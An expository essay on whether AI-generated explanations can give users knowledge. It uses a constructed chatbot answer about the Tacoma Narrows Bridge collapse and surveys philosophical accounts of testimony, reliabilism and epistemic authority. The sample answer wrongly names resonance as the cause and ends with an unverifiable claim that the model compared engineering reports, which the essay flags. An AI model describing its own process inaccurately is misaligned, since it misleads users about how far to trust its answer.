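# Knowledge and interpretation in AI-generated explanations: what they are worth as evidence and how far users can rely on them

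## What an AI explanation contains and what knowledge requires

A large language model is a computer program, trained on text, that writes an answer piece by piece, drawing each piece from a probability distribution over possible continuations. People ask such programs to explain why a medicine works or why a war began. The explanations usually mix facts with inferences from them, and sometimes include an account of how the model reached its answer, all in the same confident tone. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have long asked how someone can know something from another person's word or an instrument's reading. A newer version of that question is whether someone can know something because a language model wrote it, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about the answer.

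The answer below, which no model produced, is a constructed example of what a model might write for a user who asks why the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, fell in 1940.

> The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed on 7 November 1940, about four months after it opened. The federal engineers who investigated the collapse wrote in their 1941 report that the bridge's extraordinary flexibility had made its oscillations possible. The cause was resonance. The wind pushed on the deck in time with the bridge's natural frequency, and each push added to the motion until the deck tore apart. I compared the engineering reports on the collapse and chose the explanation that fits them best.

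The four sentences read alike, but a reader who wanted to check them would have to go to quite different places.

| Sentence | Kind | What would check it |
|---|---|---|
| The date of the collapse | Unsourced fact | Any good record of the event |
| What the engineers wrote about flexibility | Sourced fact | Their report |
| Resonance as the cause | Interpretation | Evidence about the wind and the bridge, and experts' arguments over it |
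| How the model reached the answer | Self-report | Evidence about the computation that produced the text |

The date is easy to check. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) gives the same day and puts the fall of the first 600-foot section of roadway at 11:02 a.m.

The sentence about flexibility also holds up. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941) was the engineering board's report to the head of the Federal Works Agency. Griggs (2022), an engineer who restores historic bridges, reprints its conclusions, including the one about flexibility. An attributed claim can still be unreliable, either because the engineers never wrote it or because they wrote it and were wrong. Summaries of this report differ. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the state's transport department (WSDOT), gives the board's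 finding as "random action of turbulent wind". *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge* (Green and Unruh, 2006) credits the board with recognising that the motion amplified itself. The conclusions that Griggs reprints partly support both. The board thought that turbulence had probably started the up-and-down motion, and it also wrote that twisting tended to grow once it began in a high wind. So even a simple statement of what the report found can include someone's interpretation of it.

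### Why the resonance sentence is an interpretation

An interpretation is a reading of the evidence that goes beyond what is stated in it and that a competent person could dispute. Resonance happens when a periodic push matches the frequency at which a structure naturally swings. Olson and colleagues tentatively trace the claim that resonance caused the bridge's collapse to a New York Times article published two days afterward. The article compared the bridge to a pendulum under well-timed taps. A 1960s classroom film repeated the claim on a title card, and David Halliday and Robert Resnick illustrated the resonance section of their physics textbooks with photographs of the bridge.

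The trouble is that a steady wind has no beat. Defenders of resonance usually look for one in the vortices that peel off a blunt object at regular intervals. But Green and Unruh point out that in a 42-mile-an-hour wind those vortices would have come off the deck about once a second, while the deck twisted once every five seconds. They describe the motion with a different equation, which has no outside rhythm in it at all:

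$$M\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + 2M\gamma\frac{dx}{dt} + Kx = 0$$

Here $x$ is the displacement, $M$ the mass, $K$ the stiffness and $\gamma$ the damping. Normally $\gamma$ is positive and the motion dies away. If $\gamma$ is negative, the structure oscillates close to its natural frequency, and the amplitude grows as $e^{|\gamma|t}$. A violin string vibrates in the same way, even though the player draws the bow steadily. On the bridge, the twisting of the deck shaped the airflow around it, and the airflow drove the twisting further. Engineers call this flutter. Wind-tunnel tests just after the collapse showed that the damping turned negative at a critical wind speed and became more negative as the speed rose.

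WSDOT gives flutter as the primary explanation but adds that experts still disagree about parts of it. McKenna and co-workers proposed a more elaborate oscillator, in which the supporting cables go slack and a small change in the push can produce a sudden large swing. Green and Unruh object that an engineer who walked onto the twisting bridge reported no slack cables, and that the proposal doesn't explain where the rhythmic push comes from. That seems to me a fair criticism. The simple resonance story in the constructed answer is much weaker than McKenna's proposal, so calling an explanation an interpretation doesn't make it as good as every rival.

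The self-report is true only if the answer was produced by comparing reports, and the history of the bridge cannot show whether it was. Researchers can test such claims with experiments, but a reader cannot check them from the answer alone.

### How a language model produces the answer

A language model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are not yet useful. Engineers train it on text split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To answer a question, the trained model computes the probabilities for the next token, the program running it picks a token and adds it to the text, and these steps repeat until the answer ends.

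*The Epistemological AI Turn* (Krzanowski and Lipińska, 2026) describes a model's parameters as holding statistical associations that reflect which words occur together in the training text. It adds a contested philosophical claim, that the model predicts without engaging with meaning, but the technical description is enough for the bridge example. Decades of textbooks paired the collapse with the word "resonance", so a model trained on such text may well give that word a high probability after "the cause was". The training text also includes the engineers' rebuttals, and many current models would probably answer "flutter".

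Developers then train the model further on feedback. In the common version, people compare several answers to the same question, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, worries that this rewards what the philosopher Peter Lipton calls "lovely" explanations, which are simple and satisfying, over likely ones, which are probably true. Resonance is a lovely explanation because anyone who has pushed a child on a swing can picture it. But how serious the problem is depends on who gives the feedback and how. A rater who knows some bridge engineering would mark the resonance answer down, and developers can often check answers in mathematics or computer code automatically.

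Many systems also retrieve documents. A search program finds pages that seem relevant and adds their text to the model's input, so the next-token probabilities depend on those pages as well as on the parameters. If the pages include the 1941 report, the sentence about flexibility may be based on the engineers' own words. Without retrieval, the model can produce the same sentence from its parameters, and readers can't tell the difference unless the system supplies a quotation or a link they can open.

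Some models write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the final answer. The model generates the trace token by token, like any other text, and the final answer then depends on it. This often improves results on problems with several steps. A trace about the bridge might include a comparison of the vortex frequency with the twisting frequency, which would steer the answer away from resonance. The trace might also contain no comparison of reports, even though the final answer ends with a statement that reports were compared.

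### What knowledge requires

The traditional definition of knowledge has three conditions: the proposition is true, the person believes it, and the person is justified in believing it. Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold. Someone who guesses that the bridge fell on 7 November has a true belief but no justification for it. A physics student of the 1960s who trusted Halliday and Resnick had good justification for believing that resonance brought the bridge down, but did not know it, because resonance was not the cause.

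In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a person can meet all three conditions and still seem to lack knowledge. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) retells a well-known case of this type from Roderick Chisholm. John looks into a field, sees what he takes to be a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The animal is a dog, but there is a sheep in the field where John can't see it. His belief is true and he has a good reason for it, but he is right by luck.

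The bridge answer allows a similar case. Suppose the model had no access to the 1941 report and produced the sentence about flexibility only because official reports on fallen bridges tend to blame some property of the structure. A user reads it, reasonably trusts a specific attribution to federal engineers, and forms a true belief about what they wrote. The model would have produced the same sentence even if the engineers had written something else. Most people who share the usual intuition about John and the sheep will say that this user doesn't know either. A fabricated attribution that happens to be right is also a problem for knowledge, though false ones get most of the attention, and checking it against the report will not reveal that the model made it up.

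Justification takes two forms, and a belief can have one without the other. According to internalism, what justifies a belief must be something the believer can identify by reflection, typically a reason he or she could state. According to externalism, it can be enough that the belief came from a process that usually yields true beliefs, even if the believer can say nothing about it. Reliabilism is the best-known externalist theory, and it has difficulties of its own.

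The film of the collapse shows how a good stated reason can have an unreliable process behind it. F. B. Farquharson, an engineer on the scene, timed the twisting with a stopwatch at 12 cycles a minute. Olson and colleagues found that anyone who times the familiar video versions gets 18. The technicians who transferred the film to video assumed that the cameras had run at 24 frames a second, but the one that recorded the twisting had run at 16, so the video plays at 1.5 times the real speed. A viewer who says "I timed it myself" gives a reason that most people would accept, but the number is wrong. A reliable process can also lack a stated reason behind it. Many people correctly remember a date they were taught at school but no longer know where they learned it.

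A language model may give a user an answer with reasons, citations and an account of how it was produced, all of which the user could repeat if challenged, even though the model is often wrong on such questions. Another model may be right nearly every time but give the user no way to defend the answer except to say that the model wrote it.

### Knowing a fact and understanding why it holds

Someone who reads in a reliable encyclopedia that flutter destroyed the bridge may come to know this without understanding why the bridge fell. Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, and people show it in what they can work out about cases the explanation didn't mention.

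The resonance and flutter accounts predict different effects from a stronger wind. On the resonance account, a change of wind speed in either direction should spoil the match between the push and the bridge's own frequency, and so calm the deck. On the flutter account, a stronger wind above the critical speed makes the motion worse. The state's engineer Clark Eldridge had first proposed a stiffening truss 25 feet deep, where the finished bridge had solid girders of 8 feet, and WSDOT reports that engineers who have studied his design think a bridge built to it would still be standing. Someone who understands flutter, rather than just knowing the word, can also see why stiffness against twisting would matter so much in his design. The false sentence in the constructed answer therefore does more harm than a wrong date would, because a reader who accepts resonance will also get the next question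 wrong.

A language model's explanation can be coherent but wrong, or correct but paired with advice that doesn't help, though people commonly treat coherence as a sign of understanding. Chacón Sartori tested language models on two engineering tasks, compiler optimisation (making programs run faster) and hyperparameter tuning (choosing the settings that govern how a machine-learning system trains). The study checked whether each explanation was consistent with itself, whether the mechanism it gave matched the measured changes, and whether the action the model recommended helped. The explanations were coherent in both tasks. In the task where the available measurements revealed little about the causes, the share of actions that helped was 31 percentage points higher than the share of explanations that were correct. In the task where they revealed a good deal, it was 30 points lower.

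The combined 61-point swing has a 95% confidence interval of 33 to 91 points and comes from only two tasks, so the numbers can't be generalized to explanations of history or medicine. The narrower finding, that an explanation can be coherent and lead to a good result while getting the mechanism wrong, is harder to dismiss because it needs only some clear cases. A user who accepts such an explanation will have a coherent but wrong account of the mechanism.

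### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about whether "AI knows things" often confuse three questions, which are whether the model knows something, whether the user comes to know it, and whether the user comes to understand it. Robin Hill, a computer scientist writing in Communications of the ACM, separates some of these questions by asking whether, in ordinary testimony, a speaker has to know something for a hearer to learn it, and whether the hearer has to do something with it, such as fit it into a mental model. The answers to the three questions can differ. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, even though the thermometer doesn't know it. And a speaker who knows something may fail to pass that knowledge on to a listener who has good reason to distrust him.

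Hill also suggests that users can at least learn from a chatbot's answer what many people say on a topic, and that such a consensus would seem to count as justification. However, for decades many people said that resonance brought down the bridge. A user who relied on them may have been justified, but did not come to know why the bridge fell and came away with a mistaken understanding of the collapse.

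Whether the model itself knows something depends heavily on how knowledge is defined. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people (rounded to 100 in their abstract), of whom about half called themselves philosophers and 36% computer scientists. They recruited these volunteers through mailing lists, research groups and personal contacts. Respondents rated five definitions of knowledge from 1 to 5. In the table, 4 or 5 counts as agreement and 1 or 2 as disagreement.

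| Knowledge is | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| A basic notion that no other notions define | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Belief that comes from intellectual virtue, such as aiming at truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

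Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models don't know things now and 11% said that they do. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no, a difference of roughly one person in a group of about 38. More people in both groups thought that language models could know things in theory, with 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists saying so. The gap between the professions is too wide to be explained by one or two respondents, but a survey of opinion can't settle whether language models know things. The respondents were also volunteers from mailing lists, who may not resemble their colleagues, and their answers about "now" concern the models of 2024.

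In a small demonstration from the same paper, whether a model knew a fact depended on the definition of knowledge. The researchers asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals, and it correctly said yes. It also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. The model therefore did not know that platypuses are mammals under a strict true-belief definition, which rules out holding anything that contradicts the belief. It did know under the justified-true-belief definition, because it gave correct steps when asked for a step-by-step explanation. It also passed the prediction test, since the claim that mammals don't lay eggs is right most of the time. The strict definition seems too strict, though, because many people who know what a platypus is would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a rule with exceptions.

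Krzanowski and Lipińska deny that language models have knowledge. They argue that belief is a mental state and machines have no mental states, so a language model fails the belief condition for knowledge however accurate its output. They propose a separate word, "knowledgeS", for the structured text that models produce. The argument is valid, but anyone who defines belief by what a system does will reject the premise that machines have no mental states. Krzanowski and Lipińska also grant that reliabilism could allow for knowledge in machines, and they leave that theory outside the scope of their argument.

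A user reading the bridge answer does not need to settle this dispute. Even if the model knows why the bridge fell, the user needs some way to tell whether to rely on the resonance sentence, the date, or both. If the model knows nothing, the date is still correct, and the user may still be able to learn it from the answer. The discussion below is therefore mainly about the user.

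## The view that AI output is a kind of testimony

Nearly everyone who knows when the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell learned it from someone else, in a classroom, a book or a film. Philosophers use the term "testimony" for this source of knowledge, in which one person tells another something, in speech or writing, and the other believes it. On one view, a chatbot's answers are also testimony, or belong to a new, closely related category.

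Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, shows the resemblance between AI output and testimony with two exchanges. In one, a person asks a friend who the 39th President of the United States was, and the friend says Jimmy Carter. In the other, the person asks ChatGPT and gets the same answer. Christopher Green, a philosopher who thinks that machines can testify, relies on such similarities. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, reports his argument that a belief acquired from a machine doesn't need a separate category, because it has the same content and epistemic status as one acquired from a person, the hearer forms it with the same ability, and the experience is the same. The claim about epistemic status assumes what is in dispute, but the other similarities are real.

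The obvious alternative is to treat a chatbot as an instrument, but philosophers built their theories of instruments around things like gauges. On Alan Millar's account, a driver learns from a fuel gauge because the fuel causes the needle's position and the driver can recognise what that position indicates. Freiman objects that such theories can be used to assess the instrument and the driver's eyesight, but not the content of a sentence. A user who sees a green light on a phone charger has to supply the thought "the battery is full", whereas a chatbot's answer already contains a proposition, often dozens. In the constructed bridge answer the date was right and the cause was wrong, and a single figure for the chatbot's reliability would not distinguish the two. Probably the best reason for starting from testimony is that a reader has to consider the content of each sentence and what would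 follow from it, as with a human expert's answer.

### What standard theories require of a speaker

Most philosophers who write about testimony think only people can give it. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions: a testifier must have intentions, must be open to criticism as a rational and responsible agent, and must be the kind of thing that can be trusted.

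Freiman agrees that chatbots have no intentions but doubts that testimony always needs an intention to tell. Sylvia Plath did not directly intend anyone to read her diaries, yet people still count them as testimony. Her diaries are only partly comparable to chatbot output, because Plath presumably meant something by each sentence even with no reader in mind.

Freiman quotes Sanford Goldberg's remark that when a computer supplies false information, people blame the programmer or their own use of the program. Annette Baier distinguished trusting someone, who can betray that trust, from relying on something, which can only disappoint. *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) compares a speedometer with a doctor. A speedometer that fails does the driver no wrong, but a doctor who misses a common disease deserves blame and may be legally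 liable.

Openness to assessment has the clearest connection with truth, since a speaker who could lose credibility has a motive to be careful. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2023) hold that a speaker can make assertions only if it is subject to sanction and its outputs have the function of describing. Álvarez and Espinosa report that, on this account, a generative AI could be sensitive to its standing with users, but losing that standing would not be bad for it. Training on feedback complicates the point because it can encourage accuracy, partly as reputation does among people, even if nothing is bad for the model.

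Jennifer Lackey's definition of testimony looks more welcoming. As Freiman quotes it, a speaker testifies that *p* by making an act of communication if and only if, at least partly because of the act's content, one of two conditions holds:

1. the speaker reasonably intends to convey the information that *p*; or
2. the act is reasonably taken as conveying that information.

The second condition seems to let a chatbot's output count as testimony. A user who reads that the bridge fell on 7 November 1940 reasonably takes the sentence to convey that, whether or not the program intended anything. But Lackey also holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, who have "all sorts of different intentions, desires, goals, motives", and she uses "person" broadly enough to include some animals. Perhaps only a person can perform an act of communication, in which case the second condition covers only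 people who convey more than they meant to.

The exclusion is still puzzling, because Lackey does not require a testifier to know that the statement is true. Iizuka notes that Lackey requires the statement to be reliable instead. If a hearer can learn from a speaker who doesn't know, then a chatbot's lack of knowledge is no obstacle. It is hard to see why its lack of desires and motives should be one either, since these also lead people to lie.

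Elizabeth Fricker calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" because they only sound like a live person making statements. She adds that a hearer who finds out that a machine produced the words still has her basis for believing them, so a passenger can learn the platform number from such an announcement. It is less clear how far this applies to chatbots. Álvarez and Espinosa point out that people are responsible for an airport recording and that anyone could in principle trace it back to them. By contrast, nobody at the company that trained a language model wrote the sentence about resonance or read it before the user did.

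### New categories for machine statements

Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman proposed the term "quasi-testimony" in a chapter on whether artificial entities can assert. Their definition, which Álvarez and Espinosa quote, requires that people designed the machine to produce its output in a way that feels sufficiently like testimony to the hearer. It also requires the output to conform to an epistemic norm that derives from, or resembles, the norm for testimony in the same setting. This norm gives the hearer an entitlement that theories of gauges lack. A traveller who hears a boarding call predicts from past flights that it will be right, and is also entitled to expect the airport to get it right.

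Miller and Freiman also listed differences from real testimony, including insensitivity to humour and confinement to a fixed context. These two differences described the machines of about 2020 but fit current chatbots badly. Álvarez and Espinosa give more weight to another listed difference, the moral value of honest testimony, and conclude that the likeness is superficial. They also argue that nobody can hold a generative model to the norm of testimony, because nobody can predict exactly what it will produce. That argument would also rule out holding human witnesses to the norm, since nobody can predict their exact sentences either. People apply norms to witnesses by checking and correcting what they say, and they can do the same with a model's output.

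Freiman later suggested a broader category, technology-based belief. Beliefs from instruments have a non-human source and start from signs, while beliefs from testimony have a human source and start from sentences. A technology-based belief has a non-human source but starts from sentences. This fills the gap in the classification, but Iizuka objects that Freiman gives no conditions for when such a belief is justified or counts as knowledge, although finding those conditions is usually the reason for classifying beliefs by source.

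The 2024 paper goes further and defines AI-testimony by three conditions. First, the output must state a proposition or let the hearer infer one. Second, an AI must generate the output and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other human directly involved. Third, receiving the output must feel similar to receiving testimony from a person. The second condition mostly determines which of Freiman's examples qualify.

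| Output | What composed the sentence | AI-testimony? |
|---|---|---|
| A defibrillator's spoken order to attach the pads | People, in advance | No |
| A phone reading out a brother's text message | The brother | No |
| A chatbot giving the latest count of vaccine doses from World Health Organization data | A program | Yes |
| ChatGPT's answer to a question | A language model | Yes |

A recorded train announcement does not meet the second condition, but one that an algorithm assembles from several sources of information may meet it, even though passengers hear no difference.

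Under Freiman's full definition, a person "obtains knowledge" by AI-testimony when the three conditions are met and the proposition is true. The definition does not require a reliable process, or any reason for the user to believe the output. Taken literally, it therefore counts lucky truths as knowledge, including an invented attribution to the federal engineers that happens to be right. Freiman could fix this by adding a condition about reliability, but then that condition would separate knowledge from luck, and the original three would only identify the kind of source.

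### Whether seeming human can justify a belief

The third condition is the oddest. Freiman treats it as a matter of degree, so that a humanoid robot speaking in a calm tone resembles a human testifier more than a text chat does. But if the same model produces the same sentence about the bridge through a robot and in a text chat, the sentence is equally likely to be true in both cases. If the human manner gave the user more justification, a company could increase its customers' justification by buying a better voice, without making the sentence any more likely to be true.

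The condition may be meant only to explain why people react to chatbots as they do to speakers. That is plausible as psychology, but explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't make the belief reasonable.

Manner can matter when it carries information. A human speaker who hesitates or looks away may give the hearer a reason for doubt, and an experienced listener picks up on this. Iizuka models such filtering with a simple formula. Let $a$ be the probability that an output is true and $b$ the probability that the hearer sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. The probability that a belief is true, given that the hearer has formed it, is then

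$$P(T\mid B)=\frac{ab}{ab+(1-a)(1-b)}$$

If a source is right 60% of the time and a listener correctly tells its true claims from its false ones 90% of the time, about 93% of the claims the listener accepts are true. So a fairly unreliable source can still be useful to a good enough listener. These figures are illustrative, and Iizuka says only experiments could establish how well people filter chatbots' claims in practice.

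Iizuka also suspects that users filter a chatbot's output less well when it seems human. People tend to project human traits onto programs (the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot), and a user who does so may look for signs of doubt that a person would show and a chatbot does not. If $b$ falls from 90% to 60%, the share of true beliefs falls from 93% to 69%. The formula assumes that the hearer is as good at accepting truths as at rejecting falsehoods, but a friendly manner may make people accept more of both. Someone who believes 95% of the true outputs and 90% of the false ones ends up with about 61% true beliefs, hardly better than if they believed everything. If a chatbot's human manner affects the user's justification at all, it may well weaken it.

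### Whether to change the concept

Green would extend the existing concept of testimony to machines, and the article *How is "AI testimony" possible?* also defends "technological testimony". Freiman opposes this because it would blur the line between human and non-human agents and force philosophers to rework related concepts such as trust. He prefers to keep testimony for humans and introduce a new concept alongside it.

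Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, thinks that neither redefining testimony nor defining epistemic authority so that machines qualify helps a user who must choose between two AI systems on an unfamiliar subject. New definitions can also exclude cases they should cover. Bell imagines a student who puts an essay question about the Soviet collapse to several language models and hands in one of the answers. The professor sees that a model wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Although the professor learned from AI text, the case may fail Freiman's requirement that no other human be directly involved, because the student selected the answer.

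Bell instead proposes leaving the concept of testimony alone and reasoning as if the AI were a testifier, unless it clearly differs from one in a way that matters to the question at hand. People choose between human experts by looking at their track records, their biases and whether other experts agree, and Bell applies the same tests to AI systems. The track record test transfers well, but agreement is a weaker test for AI because models trained on overlapping text may repeat the same error, as generations of physics students did after reading the same textbook. Bell's exception seems to apply when the question is whether a user may simply take a chatbot's word. Bell lists sincerity and vulnerability to the consequences of a mistake among the human traits that AI lacks, and on some theories those traits are what entitle a hearer to believe a speaker.

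In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) keep the concept of testimony as it is and draw a much harsher conclusion. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, for whom asserting something is an action that commits the speaker to defending the claim with reasons and acting on it. They argue that machines cannot assert anything because they cannot be responsible for their actions, and that a machine's outputs are "evidentially worthless" unless a person vouches for it. They illustrate this mainly with Brandom's parrot, which reliably squawks "That is red!" in front of red things without describing them as red.

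But the parrot example also shows that "worthless" is too strong. Brandom himself allows an onlooker to infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two are reliably correlated, and a reliable correlation is evidence. Sparrow and Flenady can answer that the onlooker draws the inference and is responsible for it, but the squawk is still evidence, whoever is to blame for a mistake. They also hold that AI outputs have no conceptual content. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects this, arguing that chatbots' sentences have meanings and can be true or false. If that is right, a user can work out what a chatbot's sentence means and check whether it is true, even if the chatbot has asserted nothing.

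Another way to keep a human speaker is to treat the people who wrote the training text as testifying as a group. Freiman replies that they did not intend to testify through a chatbot, and that the idea draws attention away from the engineers and companies responsible for the product. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a language model as inheriting "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". The paper predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice more consistently than the identity of sources or the defeaters (information that weakens the justification for a belief). A model might then retain the link between the bridge and resonance but lose track of who first made that link and who refuted it.

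### Default belief and who answers for errors

The practical issue behind the definitions is whether a user may believe a chatbot without first finding reasons to think it reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes the older version of this dispute, about human speakers. Reductionists hold that a hearer always needs support from sources other than the speaker's word, such as experience of the speaker's past accuracy. Anti-reductionists think hearers can be justified in believing what they are told without such support, as long as nothing counts against it.

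For reductionists, chatbots present no special difficulty, since users need independent reasons to trust any source, whether a person or a chatbot. *On trusting chatbots* (Magnus, 2025) argues that the familiar ways of judging sources work less well for chatbots. That would make the reasons harder to find, but reductionists would still require them.

For anti-reductionists, the answer depends on where the default entitlement comes from. Some hold the assurance view, on which a speaker gives the hearer a reason to believe a statement by taking responsibility for its truth. Goldberg quotes Richard Moran's description of this as the speaker's "guarantee". A chatbot cannot give one, and the companies that could give one on its behalf commonly warn users that answers may contain mistakes. On this view, a user has no default right to believe the resonance sentence, however sincere it sounds. Other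 anti-reductionists base the entitlement on the hearer's ability to filter out falsehoods. Adam Carter has made an optimistic argument of this kind about ChatGPT, but it depends on users being good at filtering out falsehoods from chatbots in particular. Until someone shows that they are, it seems safer to ask for independent reasons. These can be modest. For example, if a user has checked the chatbot's dates before and found them right, that supports the date it gives for the collapse, but not the cause.

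Someone also has to answer for a false output. Freiman calls this a problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to an output that no single person is clearly at fault, and leaves how to divide responsibility to future work. Sparrow and Flenady look for a suitably qualified person to vouch for the system, perhaps a designer or a regulator. That person need not explain how the system works and may be able to rely on having watched it perform well over time. Sparrow and Flenady warn that it can be unjust to hold people responsible for outputs they could not have checked.

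A user who passes on an AI's answer also partly vouches for it. If a teacher tells a class that resonance destroyed the bridge and a pupil objects, replying "the AI said so" may excuse the teacher for repeating the claim. To justify the claim, the teacher would have to explain why the AI is reliable about bridges.

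## The view that a reliable system gives knowledge as an instrument does

A kitchen thermometer has no intentions and isn't accountable to anyone, but people learn the temperature from it. A language model might give knowledge in the same way if it is right often enough. This view draws on reliabilism, which the American philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. On that theory, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Reading a working thermometer is such a process, because the liquid in the tube expands as the room warms. A child who can read the scale knows that the kitchen is at 20 degrees, even without having heard of thermal expansion.

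With a language model, the process runs from the user's question through the model's computation to the user's reading of the answer. If this process usually yields true beliefs, the user's belief is justified, whether or not the model understands bridges. Goldman did not fix a percentage for "usually". He added that a belief is not justified if the person had another reliable process available that would have led them not to hold it. A user who accepts the resonance sentence without opening a linked page that refutes it may therefore not be justified, however accurate the model is in general.

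### Reliable answers without reasons

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models come close to meeting this external standard but fail the internalist one. Hila uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which requires only a reliable process, and reflective knowledge, which also requires the knower to be able to justify the methods behind the belief. Hila grants language models something like animal knowledge but not the reflective kind, because they have no access to the reasons why their information is well founded and cannot weigh evidence for themselves. On this account, models pass on what people have already reasoned out, and their output is only as good as the text they learned from.

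That describes the date in the bridge answer well. It fits mathematics and programming less well, because there developers can train a model against automatic checks, and the model may find correct answers that nobody has written down. The model's lack of reasons does not by itself harm the user, since a thermometer has no reasons either.

An explanation in words can also give a reader a justification they understand themselves, which a thermometer cannot. Hila's example of reflective justification concerns transfinite numbers, which are infinite numbers of different sizes. Nobody can fully justify the belief that they exist without understanding the proof. But if a model writes out the proof and a reader follows every step, the reader has that justification and no longer depends on the model's track record. Explanations of events rarely allow this. A reader can follow the argument that the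 timing of the vortices contradicts the resonance story, but has to rely on someone else for the wind speed and the deck's motion.

Hila worries more about the effect on users. Commuters crossing a bridge rely on engineering standards they could not defend, and engineers rely on equations they did not derive. Hila accepts both kinds of reliance as long as somebody in the chain can still examine the reasons and revise the standards. If specialists also start taking answers from models without understanding them, nobody may be left who can do this, and later models will have worse text to learn from. Hila concedes that a shortage of reliable knowledge would give people new incentives to reason for themselves. Which effect would be stronger is an empirical question.

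### Reliable at what?

Magnus agrees that people can reasonably believe machines. When a shop's website lists a product as out of stock, he believes it, though he would not be shocked to find it wrong. He doubts that a chatbot deserves that much trust, because it has no single rate of true answers. The rate differs between models, and a company can change its model between conversations. The rate also varies with the topic and the wording of the question. If a chatbot stops giving a notoriously bad answer, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have fixed only that answer. Magnus thinks that knowing the algorithm and the training data wouldn't help much either, because a user still could not work out from them how likely an answer is to be true.

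Long before chatbots, critics of reliabilism raised a broader form of this difficulty, known as the generality problem. Any act of forming a belief belongs to many types of process. Someone who learns the date of the bridge's collapse from a chatbot has believed a chatbot, believed this version of it, and believed it about the date of a famous disaster. Each type of process has its own share of true beliefs, and the basic theory does not settle which share determines whether the belief is justified. The same problem arises for thermometers, since one that works in a kitchen will fail in a kiln, but a thermometer's scale usually shows its working range.

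Some invented figures show how much the choice matters. Suppose that 90% of the questions people put to a chatbot are common ones, which it answers correctly 99% of the time, and that 10% are rare ones, which it answers correctly 59% of the time. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9\times 0.99+0.1\times 0.59=0.891+0.059=0.95$$

For a thousand questions, the figures are as follows.

| Questions | Number | Right | Wrong |
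|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| Rare | 100 | 59 | 41 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |

So a person with a rare question has a 41% chance of getting a wrong answer from a system that is 95% accurate. Rare questions are a tenth of the total but account for 41 of every 50 errors. Overall accuracy also depends on who is asking. If half of an engineer's questions are rare, the same system is right for her only 79% of the time. Common topics can be risky too. The collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge is a very common subject, yet popular textbooks explained it incorrectly for decades.

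A strict reliabilist can accept all this and reply that a user who asks a common question gains knowledge and a user who asks a rare one does not, even if the two answers look equally good. Magnus's argument doesn't refute that position. He is asking how a person could decide whether to believe an answer, and being told that some answers give knowledge is little help to a user who can't tell which ones do.

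A more practical reply is to measure reliability by domain. Testers can ask a fixed version of a model questions with known answers, one field at a time, and publish the results. This works best for systems with a single task. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) writes that medical-imaging systems, for example, can come close to deserving deference if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation, keep to a well-defined domain and let clinicians second-guess odd results. Magnus similarly argues that someone who wants a good move in the board game Othello should ask a program trained only on Othello games, because a chatbot's answer may also reflect the history of the game and essays on Shakespeare's play.

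A general chatbot is harder to test, because dividing the test questions into narrower topics leaves fewer for each. If a model answers 20 questions about suspension bridges and gets them all right, its true error rate on that topic could still be nearly 14%. At that rate, it would get all 20 right about one time in 20. Good results on questions about dates would also be weak evidence of accuracy on questions about causes, and a new version of the model would need new tests. A model's stated confidence could help users recognise risky questions, but only if that confidence tracks accuracy.

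### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Even if tests establish that a system is better than its users in some field, the users still have to decide how far to defer to it, that is, to believe something because it comes from a better-placed source. The philosopher Rico Hauswald calls such systems artificial epistemic authorities. On the usual view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does, which excludes anything without beliefs. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reports that Hauswald considers denying that language models are authorities, crediting them with beliefs, or changing the usual view. Hauswald prefers the last. According to *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), his grounds are that these systems resemble human authorities in who knows more, who defers to whom and how little of the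 reasoning the user can see.

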